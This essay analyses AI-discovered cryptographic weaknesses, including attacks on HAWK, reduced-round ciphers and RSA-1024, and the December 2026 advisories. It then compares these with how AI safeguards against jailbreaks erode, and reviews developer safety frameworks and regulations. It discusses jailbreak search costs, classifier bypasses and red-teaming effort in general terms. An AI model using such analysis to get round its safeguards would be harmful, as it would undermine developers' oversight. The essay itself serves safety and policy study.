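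Less than eleven weeks later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a much faster attack on HAWK, found with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. Experts had thought that breaking HAWK-256, the smallest version, would take about 2⁶⁴ operations. The new attack needs about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. If computers doubled in power every 18 months, the same gain would take 39 years.

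The search took about 60 hours and would have cost a customer roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on running the project. Several copies of the model worked together. One dropped the crucial idea too early, and another made it work.

SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) adds that the attack recovered a HAWK-256 key in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK-256 was only a test version, and larger keys are still impractical to attack. But users would need keys twice as long to get the security the designers intended, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

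A newsletter from the company Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of its publication, and that the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition after about 17 hours. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* confirms the withdrawal. The designers had known about the attack since June, so they had already had between four and eight weeks to think about it.

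### Ciphers with fewer rounds

Anthropic also used the model to attack symmetric ciphers. As in earlier research on AES, these attacks work only on versions of the ciphers with some rounds removed.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | Impractical | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages | Under 2³⁰ messages and under an hour on a desktop computer |
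| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | Over 2⁷⁰ pairs of messages | Practical |

AES has had more scrutiny than almost any other encryption algorithm, and it lost less to the AI attacks than LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. That fits the idea that AI will find the most weaknesses in the ciphers people have studied least. Serpent fits it less well, because cryptographers studied it closely when it competed with AES to become the US standard.

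At first the model hardly tried to attack AES. In one early run, it concluded that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. The researcher then sent a handful of messages insisting on new ideas, and within days the model produced one. If the researcher had stopped after the early runs, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that a leading AI model had attacked AES without success. An AI developer that uses automated red teaming could also stop too early, so it should report how hard it pushed the red-teaming system as well as how many jailbreaks that system found.

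The AES attack took about a week to find, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. A defender may therefore hear of a serious weakness weeks before anyone can confirm it. AI developers can check most reported jailbreaks more easily, by running them and reading the answers.

### RSA-1024 gets cheaper to break

In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, had lowered the cost of forging signatures made with 1024-bit RSA keys and had also found a cheaper way to factor such keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

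This finding should have hurt very few people. NIST raised its minimum key length to 2048 bits in 2013, so anyone who followed its advice had stopped using the weaker keys long before the agents attacked them. People who ignored that advice, or whose old equipment can't use longer keys, now have less protection than they thought.

### Three announcements in five days

In the first week of December, Anthropic published one finding while the US government hinted at another, which caused confusion. Anthropic's finding, released on 1 December, was the quantum attack on lattice problems that CIRG assessed. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude model found the method, which is theoretical and far from practical. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident"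 in the mathematics of the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards over the long run.

The next day the National Security Agency (NSA), which oversees the security of the US government's classified systems, urged the owners and suppliers of those systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its new reason was that AI companies had privately reported discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use. The advisory tells operators to list their public-key algorithms and decide what to do about equipment that nobody can update.

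The cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti told Newsweek that such a warning is "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Eight large technology companies backed the government's advice the same day. But the NSA and two other US agencies judged in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Britain's NCSC kept its existing timetable and still recommended a measured approach for most users.

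On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found "weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and were no immediate threat to the public. Both had expected their own migrations to take several more years, but they now aim to complete them by the end of June 2027 and to move their critical systems before then.

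### Which algorithms?

The joint statement doesn't name the affected algorithms. Since the companies say moving to the post-quantum standards will solve the problem, the weaknesses presumably affect the public-key systems those standards replace, such as RSA or elliptic curves. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has said publicly whether the discoveries slightly weaken the affected systems or break them completely.

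Experts had already looked for clues in the NSA's wording. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, which includes the 256-bit curves that protect much of the web, but it still accepts RSA as a temporary measure. Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be urgent only if quantum hardware had also made a big advance, and the NSA mentioned none.

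Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, found this unconvincing. The NSA's 2025 guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits, so the new advisory would probably have included the same choices whether or not there was a new attack. Hurst thought the urgency might simply reflect that AI is getting better at mathematics and that the government knows how slowly it replaces its own systems.

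Hurst is right that the list alone proves little. Valsorda also notes that the NSA now accepts a hybrid of a 256-bit curve and ML-KEM, contrary to its earlier recommendations. This suggests the NSA is in a hurry, since that hybrid is the most widely available option, but a weakness in any public-key system could explain the hurry. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects this and other reactions.

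In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the security expert Schneier (2026) was surprised that the NSA recommended the post-quantum algorithms. They are newer and cryptographers have studied them less, so one might expect AI to find more weaknesses in them. Schneier inferred from the advisory that elliptic curves have a weakness, and later added that a reliable source had said P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, "was broken". That claim comes from one unnamed source, and cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can attack it in practice.

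A curve could be broken in that sense and still be safe to use this winter. For illustration, if a 256-bit curve lost as much strength as HAWK-256 did, its security would fall from 128 bits to 102, and the imaginary machine that does a billion billion operations a second would still need about 160,000 years to find one key. An attack would have to remove 48 bits of security to reduce that time to two weeks.

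Schneier's worry about newer algorithms remains reasonable even if an older one turns out to be the problem. HAWK was new, and the lattice result concerns the standards that everybody is supposed to adopt. Valsorda finds the lattice result reassuring because it suggests that AI companies have attacked ML-KEM and ML-DSA and found nothing worse. A company that keeps some discoveries secret could have found worse, but the joint statement rules out undisclosed weaknesses, though not those that next year's models may find.

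### What the margins absorbed

The July attack did not harm AES users because the full cipher has three more rounds than the version the model attacked. Users of 2048-bit RSA were also unharmed in November. In both cases, the security margin was large enough to withstand an improvement that nobody had planned for, made by a kind of AI system that did not exist when cryptographers chose the algorithm.

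The attack on HAWK-256 is less reassuring. HAWK-256's 64 bits of security were already too few for real use, but losing 26 bits, as it did, would be serious for many systems. Finding the attack took one supervisor and a few days of computing. Expert reviewers had missed it for two years, which was good evidence of what human experts could find in that time but did little to indicate what a new tool could find in a week.

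AI developers rely on the same kind of evidence but have much less room for error. Across the four versions of Anthropic's classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues compared, the number of queries needed to find a serious vulnerability rose slightly less than fourfold, or just under two bits. FAR.AI estimated that its random search for a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 would cost an attacker more than $14,000. An improvement in search methods a thousand times smaller than the one for HAWK-256 would reduce that cost to about 20 cents.

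Nobody knows whether jailbreaking could advance in similar leaps. A mathematical structure can contain a hidden shortcut that makes every key easier to find. A language model's safeguards may have nothing comparable, but nobody has shown this, and a universal jailbreak is already a shortcut of a sort. The HAWK result therefore gives developers a good reason not to claim that a safeguard will hold for a given number of years just because skilled people have failed to break it.

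### Replacing an algorithm in a hurry

HAWK was withdrawn quickly because no one was using it. Algorithms in everyday use are much harder to remove. Hurst recalls that US agencies had until December 2009 to adopt DNSSEC, a system of signatures that protects the internet's address records. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST can still find federal domains without it.

Replacing an algorithm means removing the old one as well as adding a better one. Phones and browsers keep a list of master keys, called roots, that they use to check other keys. If a company gives its customers' phones a new post-quantum root but leaves the old one on the list, anyone who can forge signatures under the old root can still fool those phones. An AI developer has the same problem if it leaves an equally capable old model unpatched.

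Hurst advises buyers to ask suppliers, before signing a contract, how to change the algorithm a device uses to check its own software, because the owner might have to replace the circuit board.

In December, organisations could switch to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which had been official standards for more than two years. For signatures that could not move straight away, Valsorda recommended P-384 or RSA as a stopgap. Anthropic apparently had no replacement ready in June, when it trained a new classifier before bringing Fable 5 back. The most useful part of crypto-agility for AI developers to copy seems to be keeping a tested safeguard ready to take over, though a reserve classifier would help only if the jailbreak that defeated the original did not also work on it.

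Hybrid schemes, which usually combine an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, look slightly less safe after that week. If Valsorda and Schneier are right, both components lost some security within days of each other. The discoveries were unrelated, but both came from AI companies testing new models on cryptography. An attacker that gets better at everything can weaken two independent protections at about the same time. The same can happen to the layers of an AI safeguard, even when they have no weakness in common.

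### Preparing for the wrong attacker

The post-quantum migration began as a defence against quantum computers, and in December it became the recommended defence against weaknesses that AI had found. It worked because the new standards rely on different mathematics, which does not share the undisclosed weaknesses. This was partly luck, because if the serious weakness had been in lattices, organisations that migrated early would have moved to the vulnerable algorithms, and only a hybrid would have protected them.

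An organisation that had listed its algorithms, replaced equipment it could not update and practised switching algorithms was better placed whatever the weakness turned out to be. An AI developer can also prepare without predicting how the next jailbreak will work. The nearest equivalents are an up-to-date list of which safeguards run where, staff who can respond at any hour, and a tested way to restrict a model without withdrawing it from everyone.

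The findings also affect z in Mosca's inequality, the number of years until attackers can break today's algorithms. Planners had treated z as a question about quantum hardware, whose progress outsiders can roughly follow. They may get no such warning of a mathematical discovery. The possibility of such a discovery also makes it more urgent to replace today's signature algorithms, because a forger with a practical attack that runs on ordinary computers could start using it the same day.

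Anthropic and OpenAI gave themselves less than seven months to finish their migrations. Few other organizations could move that fast, since both companies have many engineers and little equipment from the 1990s. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), American and British authorities are still aiming for migration at the start of 2031.

For AI safeguards, the timeline lesson applies mainly to open-weight models, because the developer of a hosted model can still revise its plan when an unexpected attacker appears, as the two companies revised their migration plans.

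### How much warning did defenders get?

In each of these cases, defenders knew about the weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it, partly because the companies with the strongest models looked for weaknesses and reported them. HAWK's designers had a few weeks' notice. The companies say they told the government promptly about the December findings, but they are keeping the exact dates secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the defenders' head start had passed before the public heard.

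The warning was also hard to act on, because a bank that doesn't know which algorithm has weakened can't decide which systems to fix first. Johnson describes the speculation that followed, including fears that the financial system was days or weeks from exposure. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, calls panic an expensive way to make major upgrades and wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. Some bitcoin owners may have reacted too. Within hours of the NSA's warning, somebody transferred 200 bitcoins out of four wallets untouched for almost 17 years, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes.

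There is a case for saying little, because a researcher who knows that an AI model found a weakness in a certain algorithm within months also knows where to look. But the hints in the advisory gave attackers much of that information anyway, while ordinary organisations had to rely on bloggers to interpret them. The companies could perhaps have named the algorithm and kept the method secret, as Babbush and colleagues did in March with their quantum attack on elliptic curves.

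Private warnings should work better for jailbreaks than for flaws in cryptographic algorithms. Millions of organisations use the same few algorithms, too many to warn without the flaw becoming public. Only a few companies run the most capable hosted models, so someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several can tell each developer privately, and each can change its safeguards within days or weeks. For an open-weight model, the only people useful to warn are those who might be harmed by its misuse.

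The head start lasts only until somebody else makes the same discovery. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests a third could. Schneier reports that OpenAI has told its researchers to stop working on cryptography. He expects this to help for a few months, until open models catch up. Soghoian thinks stopping such research is unwise and won't work, and he notes a Reuters report that the NSA has already made the AI companies halt theirs. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

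Both companies are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The security of encrypted data now depends, in a small way, on how well an AI safeguard resists jailbreaks. To protect everyone, that safeguard would have to hold until the slowest important system has migrated. For American civilian agencies, that means the end of 2031 even for priority systems. It would have to hold longer to protect traffic that somebody has already recorded. No published test supports a claim that any AI safeguard will hold for five years. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, a safeguard on a hosted model could delay attackers by about that long after the model's release. That might be enough time for Anthropic and OpenAI to finish their own migrations, but not for a hospital that has yet to list the cryptographic algorithms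 it uses.

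## What do developers and regulators require when attackers improve?

No published test shows that a safeguard will hold for years, so it matters what developers must do when attackers improve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and how it will protect a model that has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) after a new model, Astra, came close to the company's highest risk level for hacking.

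Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. The California law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the company's attempt to satisfy both, so it shows how one developer interprets them.

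| | Names the attacker's resources? | Demands a margin? | Lapses on a date? | What forces a review? | What follows a broken safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly, from small teams to state-backed users | No figure | No, but a new risk report is due every 3 to 6 months | A much more capable or riskier model | Anthropic reports notable changes, usually in its next risk report |
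| OpenAI's own framework | By skill, not budget | No figure, but test results count as a lower bound | No | A new or changed deployment, or signs that safeguards are failing | OpenAI checks the evidence and reviews the safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Assumes others may try harder than its own testers | Yes, a "safety buffer" for abilities | No | A material gain in the model's abilities | Staff use monitoring results to improve their response |
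| EU code | No | Yes, of an appropriate size | No, but the top models get a check every 6 months | Anything that materially undermines the case for safety | The developer reassesses the risk and updates its report |
| SB 53 | No | No | No, but the framework gets a yearly review | A new or substantially changed model | The developer reports it only if it leads to certain serious incidents |

### Which attackers count

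Anthropic's policy is the most specific about attackers, because it names who a developer should be able to stop for each dangerous ability. For known chemical and biological weapons, the attackers are individuals and "relatively small teams". For new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, they include a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. For a model that could automate AI research, they include users backed by the most powerful states and the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive.

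Under this scheme, a developer has to plan for stronger attackers when its model becomes more capable. If the model stays the same while novices get much better jailbreaking tools, the list of attackers it has to plan for doesn't change. The developer's claim that it can stop them might no longer be true, but nothing in the scheme would prompt anyone to check.

These pairings are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet the pairing for known weapons, but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". It does promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, but that standard doesn't rise as attackers improve. A classifier that only matched the first ones would still meet it, even if attackers had since learned to beat it in an afternoon.

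OpenAI describes attackers by skill, and its "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background and no limit on money or time. To estimate what attackers could get out of a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, using the best supporting software currently available. It treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge later, watches for new techniques, and reassesses "as needed". This is a sensible way to account for future attackers, but it applies to tests of what the model can do. For safeguards, OpenAI sets a threshold for how well each should work but doesn't name an attacker budget that each should withstand.

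### A margin for abilities and a margin for safeguards

Google DeepMind uses a safety buffer similar to a cryptographer's security margin. It defines levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm, then sets lower "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches one of those levels between full assessments. The buffer is the gap between an alert threshold and the level above it. If AI is improving too fast for the buffer, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the threshold.

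The buffer protects against a model becoming dangerous before anyone tests it again. Once the model has the dangerous ability and only safeguards prevent its misuse, the buffer does not show how much attackers can improve before the safeguards fail.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous level of ability. The company dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. The 2024 version instead called for an argument that the model was far enough from the threshold, along with informal estimates of how further research would change the results.

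The EU code comes closest to requiring a margin for safeguards. Under the version published in July 2025, the safety margin should allow for abilities improving after the assessment, errors in the assessment, and people getting round the protections, but the code doesn't specify how large it should be. OpenAI says it incorporates "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, it treats a model as having a dangerous ability when tests can't rule that out. This is again a margin for ability. A developer could apply the same caution to safeguards by assuming that a universal jailbreak exists unless testing shows that one is unlikely, though the earlier figures show that this would take a lot of testing.

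"Appropriate" may be the most precise standard available for now, because nobody knows how to measure a safeguard's strength in units that remain valid from year to year. But a regulator would find it hard to prove that a developer's margin was too small.

### Reviews are not expiry dates

None of the five sets an expiry date on permission to offer a model. They do set dates for reviews, but if a review is late, the model stays on sale, though the developer may have broken a promise. By contrast, a British car more than three years old needs a new MOT certificate every year, and the owner can't legally drive it without one, even if nothing is wrong with it.

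Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and safeguards as of up to 30 days before publication, so the information could be seven months old when the next report appears. If attackers improved as fast as the time horizons METR measures have grown, they would become nearly four times as capable in those seven months. SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks yearly, and at the same rate attackers would become about ten times as capable between reviews. Jailbreaking may not improve that fast, but these intervals are long compared with the few months by which open models trail closed ones.

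For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI checks every six months whether the safety report on its most capable models needs updating. It lists three reasons for not updating it:

- The model's abilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code's rules.

The first exception is a problem because it would cover an unchanged, year-old model even if attackers now had much better jailbreaking tools. OpenAI would still have to update the report if it had reasonable grounds to believe that something had materially undermined the case for safety. But that would depend on OpenAI noticing the better tools, which a scheduled check could have helped it do.

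### What prompts a review

Anthropic promises a new risk analysis outside its regular schedule when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also promises one within 30 days of discovering that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or from automating research. A better method of attack is not one of the listed triggers, although Anthropic's protections include red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence to keep track of jailbreaks.

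OpenAI's framework has a broader trigger for review. If the company finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. That wording would cover a published jailbreak. This provision doesn't specify how long the review may take or whether people can keep using the model in the meantime.

OpenAI's governance framework more usefully requires the company to record why it accepts a model's risks, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A developer could list the publication of a universal jailbreak, or the release of an open model that finds jailbreaks more cheaply than the red team did. Staff would then know what to watch for, and it would be harder to argue afterwards that the event didn't matter. But the requirement helps only if the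 conditions are specific.

Developers do revise their published judgements. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, after saying earlier that it might. Given suitable tools, a model at that level can find new vulnerabilities in many hardened systems and write working exploits for them on its own. Astra was the first model to receive that rating, and OpenAI said it needed stronger safeguards. The 2025 framework required the company to stop developing such a model until it had specified those safeguards.

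OpenAI changed its mind about Astra because it had learned more about what the model could do, not because people had become better at breaking safeguards. Anthropic's response to Amazon's report in June was closer to a revision prompted by a better attack, since it trained a new classifier. But Anthropic still considered the bypass minor, so it changed the safeguard more than its judgement of the risk. The December cryptography findings led to a clearer example. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own migrations because AI models had found better attacks.

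### What happens after a break

Anthropic's policy is to track notable differences between its actual safeguards and those it has described, and to report them, generally in a later risk report. It reported the contractors' unfiltered access this way, and the public learned of it about four months after Anthropic had closed the gap. One reason to wait is that announcing an open gap would tell attackers where to look, but waiting also meant that nobody outside the company could judge the risk while it existed.

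California requires faster reports but covers fewer events. As signed in September 2025, SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents mostly involve harm that has already happened, such as a death resulting from the theft of a model's weights. A published jailbreak that hasn't hurt anyone doesn't count, so the state learns of a broken safeguard through the law's reporting system only after it causes harm, unless a developer volunteers the information.

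SB 53 covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The law concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and OpenAI uses those figures in its separate governance framework. The Preparedness Framework concerns harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A jailbreak that could help someone kill 200 people would meet the law's threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's.

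None of these documents determined what happened to Claude Fable 5 in June. Two weeks after the government's order, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommended a standing process for such cases. CAISI and the NSA would meet developers every month to compare progress in attack and defence, and the government would have one place to receive reports of new jailbreaks, assess their severity and decide on a response. Monthly meetings would suit the speed of jailbreaking much better than a yearly review. They would also let developers hear about attacks on each other's models, which they can't see in their own traffic.

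### A common scale for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic had been developing one with its industry partners and feedback from the government. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published an early draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times more serious than the one below.

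The level comes from adding up scores for four things:

- How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- How many different kinds of attack it works for.
- How little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- How easily an attacker can obtain it.

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first item gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, its total score sets a minimum rating, which assessors can raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if the jailbreak works with another known weakness.

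Anthropic scores a jailbreak against the tools and public knowledge available at the time, so a rating can go out of date, as the Log4Shell example showed. If someone reassesses the jailbreak, attackers' progress affects its rating, but it doesn't affect most of the frameworks' triggers in this way.

The two sides in the June dispute could have used a shared scale to identify which fact they disagreed about, but the scale would not have settled the dispute by itself. If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could write the same exploit demonstration, that output would have scored zero on the first item, and the bypass would probably have been rated CJS-0. An official who doubted Anthropic's comparison could have used the same scale and reached a higher level. The scale covers only hacking, so it would not help with a jailbreak that unlocks biological weapons advice.

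### A minimum that rises

FAR.AI took a different approach with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its leaderboard in July. Timm and colleagues argue that it is hard to say how robust a model should be, because attackers vary and look for the weakest point, but much easier to set a minimum. Their minimum is that a model should withstand attacks anyone can readily find, with defences several developers already use in their products. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed types should reliably get a model to help with cyberattacks or with weapons capable of causing mass casualties.

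FAR.AI acknowledges that passing does not prove a model is secure. Failing is more informative, because it means attackers can break the model in a way that better engineering could have prevented. Two of the four models on the leaderboard failed in July.

FAR.AI plans to update the standard as attackers and defenders develop new tools. A developer that passed version 1.0 would then have to pass version 2.0. The version number dates the claim without requiring a forecast of how fast attackers will improve. Like the leaderboard, the standard does not yet cover attacks that adapt to a model's replies, a serious gap that FAR.AI has left for later versions.

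The standard has two other weaknesses. Developers could pass by training their safeguards against the listed techniques, without becoming much better at stopping other attacks. FAR.AI is also a private organisation and cannot make anyone take the test. GovAI points out that there is still no agreement on how safeguards against biological misuse should strengthen as models become more capable, so a regulator who wanted a rising minimum would have little else to copy.

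### Dates or events

A fixed date is easy to enforce because outsiders can easily check whether a developer has missed it, and the developer doesn't have to admit that anything has gone wrong. A requirement triggered by an event follows the threat more closely, but somebody has to notice the event. The people best placed to notice often work for the developer that would have to act, which has a reason to decide that a worrying report is minor.

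Suppose serious jailbreaks appear at random times and a developer notices half of them immediately. If the developer reviews its safeguards only when it notices a jailbreak, the other half never lead to a review. If it also retests its safeguards every six months, and each retest finds every jailbreak the developer missed, those jailbreaks go unreviewed for three months on average and six at most. Scheduled reviews are therefore most valuable for jailbreaks that nobody reported. They have to include new attacks, because rereading last year's results would miss the same jailbreaks again.

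NIST can announce end dates for cryptographic strength levels decades ahead because attackers' computers have improved fairly steadily. An expiry date for an AI safeguard would be more arbitrary. If it came too early, customers could lose access to a safe model while the developer finished its tests, and the 19 days without Fable 5 gave some idea of how disruptive that would be. If it came too late, attackers could exploit the safeguard's weaknesses for months while its certificate still looked valid. Clymer and colleagues' safety case avoids most of this problem because it relies on continuous testing and forecasts of only a month, but few developers could afford to have outsiders check such a forecast every month.

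### The developers' case against rigid rules

Anthropic has dropped some of its stricter rules. Its first policy required a full round of tests every three months. The company found that testing this often came at the expense of more thorough testing and better methods, so in 2024 it began requiring tests every six months, or sooner if a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold. It also stopped listing the exact protections that future models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". For example, a rule requiring a particular kind of classifier might stop a developer from switching to a better one.

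Google DeepMind says it can't always know in advance which protections will suit models more capable than today's best. Strong protections can also be expensive. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, and a rule requiring this method would keep imposing that cost even after somebody found a cheaper one.

Developers also cite competition. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, its firm commitments to delay its most advanced models have covered only certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong protections. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

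OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take other companies' models into account. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind considers the added risk of its own model probably low if similar models with few protections are already available. Both policies are consistent with measuring uplift, but they allow a rival's weak safeguards to lead a developer to relax its own, even though better attackers lead only to a review.

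The arguments about testing and changing technology seem right for many technical details. For example, a sixfold buffer that nobody can justify is not much better than no figure. The same arguments are less convincing as reasons to avoid deadlines for responding to a break, since a developer can promise to act within a month without saying how. Anthropic already sets itself a 30-day limit for analysing a riskier internal model.

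Flexible rules also leave developers to judge their own work. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework since May 2024. Frequent revision keeps a policy up to date, but it also lets a company change a requirement that has become inconvenient. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the latest version an improvement but says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

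SB 53 may even encourage vague promises, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. A company that promises to reassess its safeguards "as needed" can almost never be shown to have broken that promise, unlike one that promises to retest them every three months. Companies can also keep their more detailed promises in a separate document. OpenAI names its governance framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as the one that counts under SB 53.

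Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good safety argument, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. A yearly outside audit checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its safeguards were strong enough.
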